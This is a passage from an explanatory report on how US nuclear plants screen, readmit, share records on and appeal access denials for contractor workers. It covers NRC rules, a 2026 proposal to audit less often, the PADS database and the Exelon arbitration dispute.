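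Licensees can share audits. If six plants use the same screening company, one of them can audit it and the others can accept the results for the services the audit covered. Each of the others must check the report for gaps and arrange an audit of anything left out. This spares the screening company five near-identical visits, and one careful audit is probably more useful than six quick ones. But a problem the auditors miss could go unnoticed at all six plants.

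### The proposal to audit less often

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's proposed security rule of June 2026 would lengthen the time between audits and shorten the time for which licensees must keep records:

| | Current rule | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Audits of contractors and vendors | 12 months | 24 months |
| Audits of licensees' own programs | 24 months | 36 months |
| Access records kept after access ends | 5 years | 3 years |

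The proposal would double the interval between audits of contractors while lengthening the interval between licensees' audits of themselves by only half. The NRC would still have licensees audit contractors more often than themselves because contractors work outside the licensee's routine processes and are harder for the licensee to observe. That is a good reason to keep the contractor interval shorter, but it is also a reason not to double it.

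The NRC argues that the changes would cut costs and that security would remain adequate, because licensees would still have to review their programs and the NRC would still inspect them. It doesn't cite evidence that annual audits of contractors find too little to be worth doing. Auditing every 24 months may well be enough if the annual audits usually find nothing. But if they regularly find missing calls or unqualified screeners, the longer interval could let those errors continue for an extra year and affect the workers for two more outage seasons.

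The shorter period for keeping records could make this worse. If the 25 percent tolerance still applied, a plant could go 45 months between audits of its own program. If a worker left soon after one audit, the plant could then lawfully destroy that worker's file before the next. Under the current rule, the longest gap is 30 months and the plant must keep the file for at least five years.

The NRC's own inspections are shrinking as well. In June 2025, the agency issued guidance to inspect only the minimum number of samples unless a licensee performs badly, according to its *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* for that year. Its commissioners have since approved a plan to merge eleven routine security inspection procedures into four. The new procedures will use fewer resources, though the NRC says they will still cover every important part of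 a security program. Licensees' audits would then matter more, but they would also become less frequent.

### What enforcement and inspections have found

The NRC has long held licensees to account for screening failures. Its 1991 *Information Notice No. 91-59*, "Problems with Access Authorization Programs", warned that the agency could act against a licensee that failed to meet its screening commitments, whether or not the failure was intentional. It added that companies and individuals could face criminal prosecution for intentional violations, including people who knew of the wrongdoing and condoned it.

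According to The Day's *Two Millstone workers' backgrounds were falsified*, two contract workers at the Millstone plant in Connecticut gave wrong information about past arrests, and the NRC cited the plant's owner, Dominion. An NRC spokesman said the owner is responsible for all workers, including those employed by other firms. This gives owners a strong reason to check on their contractors, although a worker who lies on her questionnaire may deceive even an honest screener.

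The agency can also act against a contractor directly. In February 2005 it cited Williams Power Corporation, a contractor at the Perry plant in Ohio, for a violation of its employee-protection rules. According to the NRC's enforcement records, the agency softened the outcome that November, when the company accepted an order to improve how its workers could raise safety concerns. Neither this case nor the Millstone case involved a screening company that invented or skipped checks, and the Williams case did not concern background checks at all. We can learn from them who can be held liable, but little about how often screeners cheat.

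The NRC's internal watchdog examined the agency's oversight in the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's oversight of the Access Authorization Program* (2010). Congressman William Owens had asked for a review after the case of Sharif Mobley, a former contract worker at US plants whom Yemen had detained as a suspected militant. The NRC Office of the Inspector General made three recommendations:

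- The NRC should advise the industry to cover signs of possible terrorist intent in its behavioral observation training.
- It should get direct access to the Personnel Access Data System (PADS), the industry's shared database.
- It should write formal procedures for screening workers against terrorist watchlist records, including how often to do so.

The second recommendation is the most relevant to contractor screening. The regulator had no direct access to the shared records of whom plants had admitted and who had done the checks, so it had to go through the industry to see them. None of the recommendations dealt with licensees' audits of screening companies, but the public version of the audit is redacted and may not include everything the auditors found.

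The NRC carried out 162 security inspections in 2025, which produced 64 findings, according to its report to Congress. Six of the inspections were at two facilities that process highly enriched uranium, and the rest were at power plants. The table counts inspection procedures because one visit can complete several.

| Area | Procedures completed | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| Access authorization at power plants | 12 | 2 |
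| Access control at power plants | 53 | 3 |
| Fitness for duty at power plants | 12 | 1 |
| Access control at the two fuel facilities | 2 | 3 |
| Cybersecurity at power plants | 26 | 41 |

Nine findings therefore broadly concerned access, but only two came from inspections of the screening program. Cybersecurity accounted for most of the total. The NRC inspected screening less than half as often as cybersecurity, so the difference in findings does not mean that screening is twenty times sounder. Inspectors completed the access control procedure 53 times but the access authorization procedure only 12 times, so most plants probably had no inspection of their screening programs that year.

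Of the 64 findings, 62 were in the lowest categories of significance. The other two, both at power plants, were serious enough for stronger enforcement, but the public report omits what they were about. The NRC rated them on a scale that it uses at power plants partly for willful violations, so they could include a falsified record, but they could equally concern something else.

The total was 48 percent lower than in 2024, when the agency completed 180 inspections. The NRC attributes much of the drop to fewer findings in areas such as cybersecurity and access control, and to its new approach to inspection. A lapse in federal funding also halted routine security inspections from October 1 to November 12. With fewer inspections and smaller samples, the agency would have found fewer problems even if plants had not improved.

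The figures also don't separate contractors' employees from permanent staff, or give the number of files that inspectors read. Two findings would be worrying in fifty files but reassuring in five thousand. The figures don't distinguish a late audit from a reference that a screener made up, either.

Inspectors mainly examine screening programs. For plants under construction or preparing to restart, the NRC's *Access Authorization* (2024) directs them to verify that the licensee follows its approved security plan and has measures to ensure that the people it admits are trustworthy. An inspector can confirm that a worker's file contains every required document without learning whether the worker is honest. For example, a file with a convincing fake reference would look complete, and the inspection would miss the fake unless someone called the number listed.

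## Readmitting workers who move from plant to plant

A transient worker may need access at several plants in a year. Repeating every check each time would be slow and would mostly confirm what the last plant's checks had found. Section 73.56 therefore lets a licensee rely on information that other licensees and contractors have gathered and repeat only some of the checks. How much it must repeat depends mainly on how long the worker has been away.

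This approach predates the current rule. In a 1991 guide, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission wrote that it was "not feasible" to require a full psychological assessment and background investigation after every break of a year or less.

### What a licensee must check again

The Code of Federal Regulations sorts returning workers into four tiers by the length of their absence, and the Nuclear Energy Institute's manual fills in the details:

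| Time away | What the licensee must check again |
|---|---|
| Up to 30 days | Consent, personal history and identity |
| 31 to 365 days | The same, plus employment since she last had access (the longest job in each month) |
| More than 365 days but less than 3 years | Consent, personal history and identity; employment since she last had access (every job in the past year, and the longest job in each earlier month); credit, references, FBI record and psychological assessment |
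| 3 years or more | Everything, as for a first-time applicant |

A welder's absence runs from the day after her access ended to the day she applies, not the day she starts work. If her contractor submits the application on day 360, she may avoid a psychological assessment that she would need if it applied on day 370.

The regulation and the manual use the words "update" and "reinstatement" in opposite senses, so it is safer to go by the length of the absence than by the name of the tier. For absences of 31 to 365 days, the regulation is less clear than the table. It first applies the whole background investigation to returning workers, then describes only the employment check for this group. The manual doesn't call for a new credit report, new references or a new FBI check.

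For most returning workers, the employment check covers the whole time since a plant last vouched for them. It goes back only three years, though, so it misses most of a ten-year absence. The check is also less thorough after a short absence. If a welder has been away for five months, screeners contact only the employer she worked for longest in each month, whereas after 14 months they contact every employer from the past year. If a warehouse fired her last month after a week's work, screeners are therefore more likely to miss the firing after the five-month absence.

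These shortcuts are only for workers who left on good terms, meaning the plant no longer needed them but still considered them trustworthy. If a licensee denied a worker access or ended her access for cause, she must go through the full initial process, however short the gap.

### Drug and alcohol tests

The fitness-for-duty rules in Part 26 add their own requirements, which also depend on the length of the absence. The Nuclear Energy Institute's manual sets them out as follows:

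| Time away | Test before access |
|---|---|
| Up to 5 days | None |
| 6 to 30 days | A one-time random draw decides whether she takes a test |
| 31 to 365 days | Negative alcohol test and a drug specimen, with the drug result to follow |
| More than 365 days | Negative results for both alcohol and drugs |

The random draw must give the worker at least the chance of selection she would have had during 30 days in the normal testing program. Plants test contractors' workers at an annual rate of 50 percent, so that chance is about 4 percent. She needs no test if she stayed in a random testing and behavioral observation program throughout the gap, however long it was.

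A worker loses access for at least 14 days after a first confirmed positive test. She can return only if a qualified professional finds her fit for duty and she gives a new specimen while someone watches. She then faces at least 15 unannounced tests over three years. A transient worker may not hold access often enough to complete them in that time, so the licensee can extend the period to five years. If she moves to another plant, the new licensee must make sure that the testing and any treatment continue.

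### Entering before the checks are complete

Normally the reviewing official can't admit anyone until every check is complete. The main exception is for workers who have been away for 31 to 365 days. The Code of Federal Regulations lets a licensee restore their access first and finish the employment check within five business days.

Under the regulation, the licensee can take another five business days if the delay is outside its control and it knows of no potentially disqualifying information about the worker from the past five years. The Nuclear Energy Institute's manual states the second condition more narrowly, ruling out an extension only for drug or alcohol information that no licensee has reviewed. A recent theft conviction therefore wouldn't prevent an extension under the manual, though it apparently would under the regulation.

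If the check is still incomplete after the extension, the licensee must withdraw her access until it is done. The manual allows no extension for a drug result, which the licensee must have within five business days of taking the specimen. Withdrawal for either reason does not count as a denial. The licensee records the withdrawal for other licensees but may not disclose it in response to a background inquiry. Once the missing information arrives, the licensee must remove anything from her records that links her to the withdrawal.

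A worker may have done something disqualifying while she was away and left it off her questionnaire. Suppose a shipyard fired her in August for threatening a supervisor. If the shipyard is slow to reply, she could work at the plant for two weeks in October before anyone there finds out. That is more than a third of an average outage, and section 73.56 doesn't bar her from vital areas in the meantime.

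The exception lets a worker who changes plants start roughly a week sooner. Because former employers have three business days to respond, even a routine employment check can take most of a week. Without the exception, a plant that needed a replacement welder at short notice could go without one for a fifth of the outage.

On balance, the exception seems reasonable. It covers only people who have passed a full investigation and left their last plant on good terms, and the unchecked period is never longer than a year. A contractor can also reduce the risk by starting the employment check as soon as the worker applies. A plant that wanted more protection could keep returning workers out of vital areas until their former employers replied, although some of these workers would have been hired to work in those areas.

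The case for admitting people before their drug results arrive is weaker. In its June 2026 proposal, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission reports that contractors' workers test positive two to three times as often as licensees' own employees. The delay is also less of a problem than it used to be. Some plants once tested urine on site so they could admit outage workers quickly, but none does now, because outside laboratories now report negative results much faster.

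The exception doesn't help people who need only an authorization, such as a software engineer who works remotely. The licensee must finish her employment check and drug screening before recertifying her. The rule gives no reason for treating her more strictly than the welder, though the urgency of an outage probably explains it.

### One welder, five outages

Suppose a welder passes the full set of checks for her first outage, which ends in March 2021, and then works four more:

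| Access ended | Next application | Time away |
|---|---|---|
| March 12, 2021 | April 1, 2021 | 20 days |
| May 7, 2021 | October 7, 2021 | 5 months |
| November 12, 2021 | January 12, 2023 | 14 months |
| March 17, 2023 | March 20, 2026 | 3 years and 3 days |

In April 2021, she signs a consent form, updates her personal history and proves her identity. She will probably not need a drug test. She can start work once she has finished any training the new plant requires.

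In October, she must pass an alcohol test and give a specimen for drug testing. Say the plant restores her access on Tuesday, October 12, and takes the specimen that morning. Both the drug result and the employment check are due by October 19. If a former employer delays the employment check, the plant can extend that deadline to October 26. If the check is still incomplete after that, the plant must withdraw her access.

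By January 2023, she has been away for more than a year and has to do much more. Screeners contact every employer she has had since January 2022 and, for each earlier month back to November 2021, the one she worked for longest that month. She also needs a new credit report, two new developed references, an FBI check and a psychological assessment. All of this must be done before she arrives, so her employer should apply well before the outage.

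In March 2026, she starts again as if she had never worked at a plant. She would have needed nearly all the same checks if she had applied a week earlier, because the big increase in screening comes after one year without access rather than three. The main difference is that she must now disclose her criminal history back to her eighteenth birthday, instead of only since she last had access.

### Keeping an authorization current between jobs

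The welder could have avoided most of these repeat checks if her employer had kept her in a licensee-approved program. Under the Nuclear Energy Institute's manual, once a licensee has certified a worker's authorization, a contractor with an approved program can maintain it between jobs. To do so, the contractor must:

- keep her under behavioral observation, with up-to-date training;
- keep her in a random drug and alcohol testing program;
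- have a supervisor review her every year;
- arrange new credit and criminal checks when they fall due.

When a worker moves to another company's plant, that plant needs her consent, proof of her identity and a request for access, and it must confirm that her training is current. It does not run a new background investigation, even if she last entered a plant two years ago. She can hold authorizations at several plants at once, which helps a vendor that sends the same specialists around the country.

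The Code of Federal Regulations requires the new licensee to ensure that the contractor has properly maintained each part of the program, and the manual requires the licensee to document this.

If a worker spends more than 30 continuous days outside any approved program, the licensee must end her authorization, because the system replaces repeated investigations with continuous observation. Her old results remain useful while trained people see her regularly and she is subject to random tests, but the longer she goes unobserved, the less reliable they are as evidence of what she is like now.

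The arrangement probably suits vendors' permanent staff better than people hired for one outage at a time. A field engineer at a reactor vendor has a supervisor all year, but a welder may have no employer between outages and so no program to stay in. Even if a contractor keeps her employed, her supervisor may hardly see her for months. In that case section 73.56 requires the supervisor to interview her as part of the annual review, but a supervisor learns much less from one conversation a year than from working alongside someone.

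### Temporary access before the 2003 order

Plants used to have a quicker way to admit newcomers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1991 guide accepted industry guidelines that allowed temporary unescorted access for up to 180 days while screeners finished their work. The utility had to:

- check one form of photo identification;
- confirm that the worker had passed a psychological evaluation within the past year;
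- run a credit check;
- get a recommendation from one developed reference who had frequent, direct contact with her;
- check her employment for the past year;
- show that it had requested an FBI check.

The plant could admit a worker without the FBI results. A full investigation at the time called for four references and an attempt to verify five years of employment, with a minimum of three years. The 180-day limit was about five times the length of a typical outage today, so a worker could arrive, do her job and leave before the plant learned that she had a serious criminal record.

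The guide called it a misuse of the provision to grant the same person one temporary authorization after another, and it didn't let workers transfer a temporary authorization to another licensee. But the warning about misuse concerned repeated grants by the same licensee, so it didn't clearly stop a second licensee from running its own short set of checks and temporarily admitting the same worker.

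The industry guidelines relaxed screening further for outages. While a reactor was in cold shutdown, a utility could give unescorted access to people it had not put through the screening program. They could enter the protected area and any "devitalized" areas, which temporarily did not count as vital. Before restart, plant staff had to inspect those areas for tampering and make sure the necessary systems worked. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, however, required a licensee to get approval for extra protective measures before granting this access, and expected those measures to be extensive.

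The January 2003 order probably ended temporary access, but much of it is confidential, and the best evidence comes from later documents, which can't prove this on their own. The Nuclear Energy Institute's manual, which includes the less sensitive parts of the guidance issued with the order, has no temporary category. The current section 73.56 has none either, and it requires the reviewing official to evaluate all the required information before admitting a newcomer.

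The rules for returning workers also became stricter. Under the 1989 industry guidelines that the 1991 guide accepted, a utility could restore access to a worker who had been away for up to a year once it had verified her identity. The NRC expected the utility to find out what she had been doing while away, but the guidelines didn't require an employment check. Another utility could accept her authorization on similar terms.

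The old and new exceptions therefore carry different risks. The old one let a plant admit a stranger for six months without seeing her FBI record, while the new one lets it admit someone the industry already knows for up to two weeks before hearing from her recent employers.

### Escorting as an alternative

A plant can still bring in someone it hasn't fully screened if an escort stays with her and watches her work. This makes sense for a specialist who is needed for a day. It would be a poor way to staff a whole outage, because the escorts must themselves be screened and can't do much other work while escorting. An escort would notice if a welder wandered off, but may not know enough about welding to spot sabotage, such as a deliberately weak weld.

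Under the Code of Federal Regulations, if one licensee has given a worker access-denied status, no other licensee may let her into a protected or vital area, even with an escort, until she successfully completes the full initial process. Until then, she also may not take electronic actions that could harm a plant's safety, security or emergency response, even under supervision. This is sensible, since an escort has only a moment to stop someone who intends to do damage.

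The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's June 2026 proposal would give escorts a larger role at plants under construction. Workers who build equipment important to safety or security, or who direct that work, must currently belong to a fitness-for-duty program. The proposal would let a licensee escort them instead. The escort would have to observe the worker directly and belong to a fuller fitness-for-duty program that includes drug and alcohol testing. The licensee would need written procedures for escorting.

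The idea comes from the construction of Units 3 and 4 at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. In June 2019, the NRC gave the licensee an exemption that allowed it to escort construction workers. The agency now argues that making this option generally available would add flexibility and could cut costs, especially for people on site only briefly.

A second proposed change also draws on Vogtle. New plants must currently have their full access authorization program in place before fuel enters the protected area. The proposal would let them wait until they are about to load fuel into the reactor. The NRC reasons that fresh fuel is no more dangerous in storage at the plant than it was on the way there.

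The argument for escorting is strongest early in construction, when there is no fuel on site and a saboteur could not cause a reactor accident. But a worker who is drunk, careless or malicious could leave a hidden defect in equipment the plant will later depend on. An escort might notice that a worker was unsteady on her feet, but would be less likely to detect a drug habit that a test would reveal. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission cites its experience at Vogtle without saying how many workers the licensee escorted or what problems it found. In the same proposal, the agency would keep random testing at 50 percent for contractors' workers while halving the rate for most licensee employees, because contractors' workers test positive more often. That higher rate is a reason to be careful about exempting short-term construction workers from testing.

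## The shared industry database and the right to contest a denial

A plant can rely on another plant's checks only if it can find out what they covered and how they turned out. US plants do this through the Personnel Access Data System (PADS), a database that the nuclear industry runs. They also use it to see which workers other plants have denied access, so one company's decision can keep a worker out of plants across the country.

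### How the industry built PADS

*The nuclear employee data system*, a journal article, describes a pilot project that a group of utilities paid for because they struggled to process large numbers of temporary workers during outages. The utilities planned to standardize the minimum information each would accept from the others when a worker arrived and the information each would supply when the worker left. They sorted this information into six categories: personal, security, radiation protection, respiratory protection, medical and training.

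The pilot was probably the forerunner of PADS. According to Areva's *Nuclear Measurement plays an important role in Nuclear Power Plant staffing* (2010), a group of utilities started PADS in the early 1980s for the same purpose, agreed on its rules in 1988 and had it running by 1989. The Nuclear Energy Institute took over its oversight in 1994.

In 2010, Areva, a nuclear equipment and services company, ran PADS with a handful of employees. All 104 US power reactors took part, and the database held records on more than 400,000 workers. It stored their training and radiation doses as well as their access and fitness-for-duty records.

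The NRC doesn't run PADS, but its rules require licensees to share much of what the database contains. The NRC's *Minutes of Public Meeting with the Nuclear Energy Institute* (2001) record that its staff met the institute in June 2001 to discuss "implementation issues".

### Why a common standard had to come first

The access records in PADS are mostly dates. Under the Nuclear Energy Institute's manual, a plant that admits a welder must enter the date of its decision and the dates of her psychological assessment, FBI record, drug and alcohol specimen, background investigation and training. The entry also names the company that holds the psychologist's report and the notes of calls to former employers, which the manual doesn't require the plant to upload.

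A completion date in the database is useful only if every plant knows which checks it covers. Suppose plant A records that it finished the welder's background investigation on March 3. If plant A phones every employer from the past year but other plants phone only one, plant B can't tell from the date how much it still has to check. It would have to ask for the whole file or start again, and the database would save little time. The utilities behind the pilot faced this problem because each collected different information. *The nuclear employee data system* explains that the project's success depended on the utilities first agreeing on common requirements, procedures and documents.

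The industry now does this by contract. A licensee that joins PADS signs a participation agreement that commits it to following the Nuclear Energy Institute's manual. It must use the manual's criteria to develop any access or fitness-for-duty information it shares. Other organizations can join if they commit to following the same manual and the NRC's access and fitness-for-duty rules.

The agreement standardizes how screeners collect information more than how reviewing officials judge it. Officials share some guidance in a confidential supplement to the manual, but two of them could still disagree about the same file. This matters little when plant B accepts the date of a completed FBI check, because plant B's own official still decides whether to admit the worker. It matters much more when plant A records a denial, because other plants then have to act on the judgment of plant A's official.

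### What plants share

Every entry gives the worker's name, date of birth, citizenship and, if she has one, Social Security number. The rest depends on what happened to her application or access. The main items under the manual are:

| What happened | What other plants can see |
|---|---|
| A plant granted access | Her employer, the dates of the decision and the main checks, and who holds the files |
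| Her access ended | The date, and whether it ended favorably |
| Her employer no longer needed access for her | Nothing, if no check was complete and nobody had found anything unfavorable; otherwise the checks under way or finished, and the outcome of any unfavorable finding |
| She withdrew her consent | The date, and which company holds the withdrawal |
| A plant denied her access | The date, whether she lost access she already had, and which company holds more information |
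| She is in follow-up drug or alcohol testing | The start and expected end dates, the number and frequency of tests, and whether she is in treatment |

Contractors often apply long before an outage, so some jobs fall through during screening. Under the Nuclear Energy Institute's manual, if the welder has already given a drug specimen, the plant must still have it tested and record the result. Otherwise a contractor that expected a bad result could withdraw the application and try another plant. If the welder leaves before the reviewing official has judged an unfavorable finding, the plant enters "Admin Data" in the database and names the company that holds the information, so the next plant can ask it.

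Serious drug and alcohol violations have their own entries, which do give the reason for the denial. NRC rules impose a five-year denial for some violations and a permanent one for others. PADS users can't record a new application from the worker while the denial is in force.

Only authorized licensees and contractors can add or change data, and each user may enter only the kinds of information within their competence. Users also sign a confidentiality agreement. The Code of Federal Regulations requires plant A to give plant B information about a denial if plant B requests it and the worker has signed a release. NRC staff and the people deciding her appeal can review the records without her consent.

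The worker's consent form must explain that plants use PADS. By signing it, she releases the institute and the companies in PADS from liability for the authorized use of her information. The form includes a statement that nobody forced her to sign, but a plant can turn her down for refusing to let it share her information, so she can hardly work at a nuclear plant without agreeing.

Under paragraph (o)(6) of section 73.56, any licensee or contractor that learns something new about a worker must correct or add to the shared record, and must give same-day notice of anything unfavorable. When the database is down, staff exchange the information by hand and enter it later. A separate industry document provides a sample form for this manual exchange. Plants can also exchange records by hand with sites outside the system, such as decommissioned plants.

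### How one denial leads to another

Suppose the welder applies to plant A in September and leaves out a job at a shipyard that fired her for threatening a supervisor. A screener finds out, and the reviewing official decides that she hid it deliberately. Plant A denies her access on September 14. It records the date in PADS and names itself as the company with more information, but it doesn't have to enter the reason. It must also notify any other plants where she has access.

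In October her contractor applies for her at plant B. She has to disclose the earlier denial, and plant B will see it in PADS anyway. Because she has access-denied status, plant B can't let her in, even with an escort. Her contractor can't sign her in as a visitor either, because under the Nuclear Energy Institute's manual, plants check visitors against PADS each day before their first entry. The only exceptions are NRC employees and emergencies, such as an ambulance call.

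Plant B can still clear her. Its reviewing official can get the details from plant A, put her through the full initial process and reach his own conclusion. He might learn that the supposed threat was a misunderstanding, or that the shipyard had confused her with someone else. Access-denied status prevents plant B from admitting her based on old checks or under escort, but it is not formally a ban from the industry.

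But plant B has little reason to go through the full process during an outage. It takes time, and the contractor can probably send another welder. If plant B admitted her and something went wrong, its managers would have to explain why they had overruled plant A. Plant B may therefore tell the contractor to find someone else. If the contractor then withdraws her application, plant B has not formally denied her, so she probably has no decision there to appeal. She would have to challenge plant A's decision instead.

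An old denial may be harder to challenge. Under Revision 4 of the manual, from 2014, licensees are to make denials since January 1, 1997, identifiable to each other. But a plant has to keep the file behind an ordinary denial for only five years, or until any related legal proceedings end, if that is later. A plant looking into a ten-year-old denial might therefore find the entry but no evidence. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has proposed cutting the five years to three, which would make this more likely. For the five-year and permanent drug and alcohol denials, plants must keep the files for 40 years under the manual, unless the NRC decides sooner that they are no longer needed.

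### Appealing to the company that said no

The welder can ask plant A to reconsider. Paragraph (l) of section 73.56 requires the plant to tell her the grounds for its decision and let her provide more information. If she asks for a review, impartial and independent managers must carry it out. The Code of Federal Regulations also requires the plant to promptly give her all the information about the denial if she requests it in writing, though the plant can black out personal details such as the name of a source.

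She could use this process to clear up a simple mistake. If the shipyard confused her with another worker, a letter from the shipyard should settle the matter. An unnamed former coworker's claim that she was unreliable is harder to answer, because she may not know who made it or why.

The Nuclear Energy Institute's manual requires the reviewer to be at least as senior as the official who made the decision and to work outside the access and fitness-for-duty programs. If the worker wins, the plant must update her records and correct or delete anything the review found inaccurate. A contractor may have its own appeal process for its employees, but the plant still decides on access.

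The reviewer works for the company that denied the worker access. That company takes a risk if it admits someone dangerous, while the worker bears much of the harm if she is wrongly excluded. The reviewer therefore has a reason to resolve doubts against her, even if nobody intends to treat her unfairly.

A worker who contests a denial can't have access while the review is under way. That makes sense for security, because the plant has just found her untrustworthy and that finding still stands. But paragraph (l) sets no deadline for the review. If it takes six weeks, she can lose a whole outage's pay even if she wins.

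### The fight over outside arbitrators

Some unions' contracts with plant operators let a worker take a dispute to an arbitrator, a private individual whom both sides accept and whose decision is binding. According to Justia's *Exelon Generation Co., LLC v. Local 15, Int'l Bhd of Elec. Workers* (2012), the NRC maintained from 1991 to 2009 that arbitrators could review denials of access at unionized plants, and courts agreed. The agency rewrote section 73.56 in 2009, leaving it unclear whether arbitrators could still do so.

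Exelon Generation, a large plant operator, fired two employees. According to Posner (2012), in *Exelon Generation Company, LLC v. Local 15, International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers*, one had failed a drug and alcohol test and lied about his substance abuse, and the other had lied about his alcohol abuse. Exelon also revoked their plant access because it considered the lies a sign that they were untrustworthy. Their union took up both cases. Before an arbitrator could hear them, Exelon asked a federal court to declare that an arbitrator could give the men their jobs back but not their access.

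Since both jobs required access, a worker could then win his case and still be unable to return to work. The Electrical Worker, the union's newspaper, made this complaint in *IBEW Nuclear Plant Workers Win Court Case* (2012).

The trial court sided with Exelon, but the US Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit reversed its decision on March 29, 2012. The judges saw "no doubt" that the 1991 version of paragraph (l) had allowed arbitration, according to the Wisconsin Law Journal's *Labor — nuclear power plants — security clearance* (2012). They concluded that the NRC would not have abandoned such an important and disputed policy without saying so in the new rule or while writing it. Arbitrators could therefore review a denial and order a plant to restore access. Because the court was interpreting the regulation, its ruling doesn't show that arbitration is good for security.

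The Seventh Circuit's *Exelon Generation Company, LLC v. Local 15* (2012), as corrected in May, recognizes another possible remedy in a footnote. It cites the NRC's 1991 position that a worker whom a plant had wrongly denied access could sue in state or federal court. This could help workers without a union, but a lawsuit could easily outlast several outages.

Exelon asked the full court to rehear the case, and the court refused on May 31. Judge Richard Posner agreed that the ruling was legally sound but called the result "disturbing". He objected mainly that no public official reviewed these decisions. Either the company or a private arbitrator had the last word, even though an unreliable employee could do catastrophic damage at a nuclear plant.

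Posner also distrusted arbitrators' incentives. They need both unions and employers to keep hiring them, so they may try to give each side part of what it wants. In a labor case, a typical compromise is to give the worker his job back without back pay, as a last chance. That can be a sensible way to settle a dispute about discipline, but it suits access decisions poorly because a plant either lets someone in or keeps him out. The evidence for this tendency is mixed. Posner cited a study that didn't find it in disputes over foreign investment, but doubted that the finding applied to labor cases.

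He wanted the NRC or Congress to let employers and workers take these decisions to a government reviewer. He also suggested that an arbitrator should be able to restore access only after finding the worker right in all respects. Under that test, a man who had lied about his drinking would not regain access even if the arbitrator thought firing him was too harsh.

### The NRC starts a rule and drops it

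On January 25, 2013, the Nuclear Energy Institute petitioned the NRC to change the regulation so that no third party could overturn a licensee's denial. The agency agreed to speed up its review because the outcome would affect pending arbitration cases, according to its reply to a letter from Senator Ron Wyden (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2013). At least one lawyer urged the agency to reject the petition (*Comments on Petition for Rulemaking*, 2013). In March 2015, the NRC announced that the institute had withdrawn the petition but kept the right to file again.

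The agency's staff then took up the same idea, recommending in November 2015 a fast-tracked rule to make clear that only licensees could make final decisions on access and fitness for duty. In June 2016, the commissioners told them to use the normal, slower process and to include a "robust appeal process" for workers.

The International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW), the union in the Exelon case, opposed the rule. Its utility director, Jim Hunter, argued in IBEW's *Unescorted Access Changes Threaten to Leave Nuclear Workers at Risk* that a manager who disliked an employee could fire him and make sure he would "never work in the nuclear industry again". Bill Phillips, whose local represented nearly 1,600 workers at five Exelon plants, called losing access "essentially a career-ender". Both men spoke for one side of the dispute, but Posner, whose view of arbitrators was very different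 from the union's, also wrote that a revocation might bar a worker from his chosen field.

The commissioners ended the rulemaking in August 2019, in a 3-1 vote. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Access Authorization and Fitness-for-Duty Determinations* (2019) gives figures that the IBEW had supplied:

| IBEW cases over 32 years | Workers |
|---|---|
| Lost access and their jobs | 371 |
| Went to arbitration | 46 |
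| Returned to work | 14 |

About one in eight of these workers went to arbitration, and three in ten of those returned to work. The figures came from local unions and may be incomplete. They don't cover other unions or people who brought cases on their own.

The NRC knew of no harm to safety or security from any of the 14 reinstatements, and of no problem in four other cases in which arbitrators had reversed Exelon's access decisions. This is only weak evidence that the arbitrators were right, because sabotage is so rare that even a group of badly chosen workers would probably cause none. The small number of cases does suggest that arbitration seldom puts a rejected worker back in a plant. NRC staff also pointed to the plants' other layers of security, and estimated that the rule would have a net cost of $4.5 million.

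In one of the Exelon cases, an arbitrator's ruling led the company to remove disqualifying information about a worker from PADS, the shared industry database. The NRC found that this broke its rules, which require a licensee to make sure that such information stays in the database. It recorded a violation but didn't issue a formal citation. The worker never returned to the plant.

An arbitrator can therefore overturn a denial but can't always clear the worker's record. If the information stays in PADS, another plant may see it and turn him away. According to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Ends Rulemaking on Third-Party Reviews of Access Authorization* (2019), a licensee that restores a worker's access could also face enforcement action, a risk the NRC left open when it dropped the rule. A plant may have to choose between disobeying an arbitrator and risking enforcement action by the NRC.

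### Should one plant's denial affect a whole career?

The case for sharing denials is strong because one careful screener can then protect every plant. Without PADS, the welder could apply to plant B the day after plant A rejected her. Plant B's screeners might never hear about the shipyard, particularly if it was a short job from two years ago. Someone determined to get in could keep applying until a busy screener missed the problem.

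The drawback of a shared database is that one careless or spiteful official can harm a worker's prospects at every site that uses it. The official doesn't have to prove misconduct in court, and the worker may never learn who spoke against her. She may also have made enemies by reporting a safety problem. The consent form preserves her legal right to raise safety concerns, but she would still have to show that the plant denied her access in retaliation.

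Revision 4 of the Nuclear Energy Institute's manual offers a possible compromise that lets plants keep sharing denials without leaving the final decision to the company that issued them. A worker who has lost existing access and then lost an internal review can ask for a three-person panel. The plant chooses one member, the worker chooses another, and the third is an independent reviewer who has passed a background investigation and been trained in the access rules. The panel decides by majority, and the plant must accept its decision unless doing so would violate NRC rules.

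This would answer part of Posner's objection, because the independent member would know the access rules and would not be settling a pay dispute. But the NRC's June draft guide still endorses the manual's previous revision, so plants may not be using the panel. The manual also excludes drug, alcohol and medical cases, and people a plant denied because of a felony conviction. The two sides can't cross-examine witnesses, and the worker must pay half the costs. The manual declares the result final and rules out review by any third party. This conflicts with the Seventh Circuit's decision when a union contract provides for arbitration.

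The panel would not help a welder whom plant A rejected on her first application, because she had no access to lose. Arbitration might not help her either. The 2012 case concerned Exelon's own employees, whose union had a contract with the plants' operator. If her union's contract is only with her contractor, an arbitrator under that contract probably can't order plant A to admit her.

First-time applicants and contractors' workers should be able to take a denial to the panel, and the plant should pay for it. Some would contest well-founded denials, which would take up managers' time. But they would stay outside the plant until the panel decided, so the review would add little risk while it was under way.

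## Watching contractors after they are admitted, and cases that were missed

The checks before entry tell the plant about the welder's past. Once she has her badge, the plant needs other controls to notice if she changes, or if the first checks missed something. These controls suit permanent staff better than outage workers, because several of them operate once a year or less often and she may be gone in four weeks:

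| Control | How often it operates | During a four-week stay |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioral observation | Continuously | Applies every day |
| Self-reporting of arrests | After each event | Applies every day, if she is honest |
| Random drug and alcohol tests | 50 percent a year | About a 4 percent chance of a test |
| Vital-area list | Re-approval at least every 31 days | Probably one re-approval |
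| Supervisory review | Every 365 days | Only if it happens to fall due |
| Criminal and credit rechecks | Every 5 years, or 3 for critical jobs | Only if they happen to fall due |

For most of her stay, the plant therefore depends on what the people around her notice and what she chooses to report.

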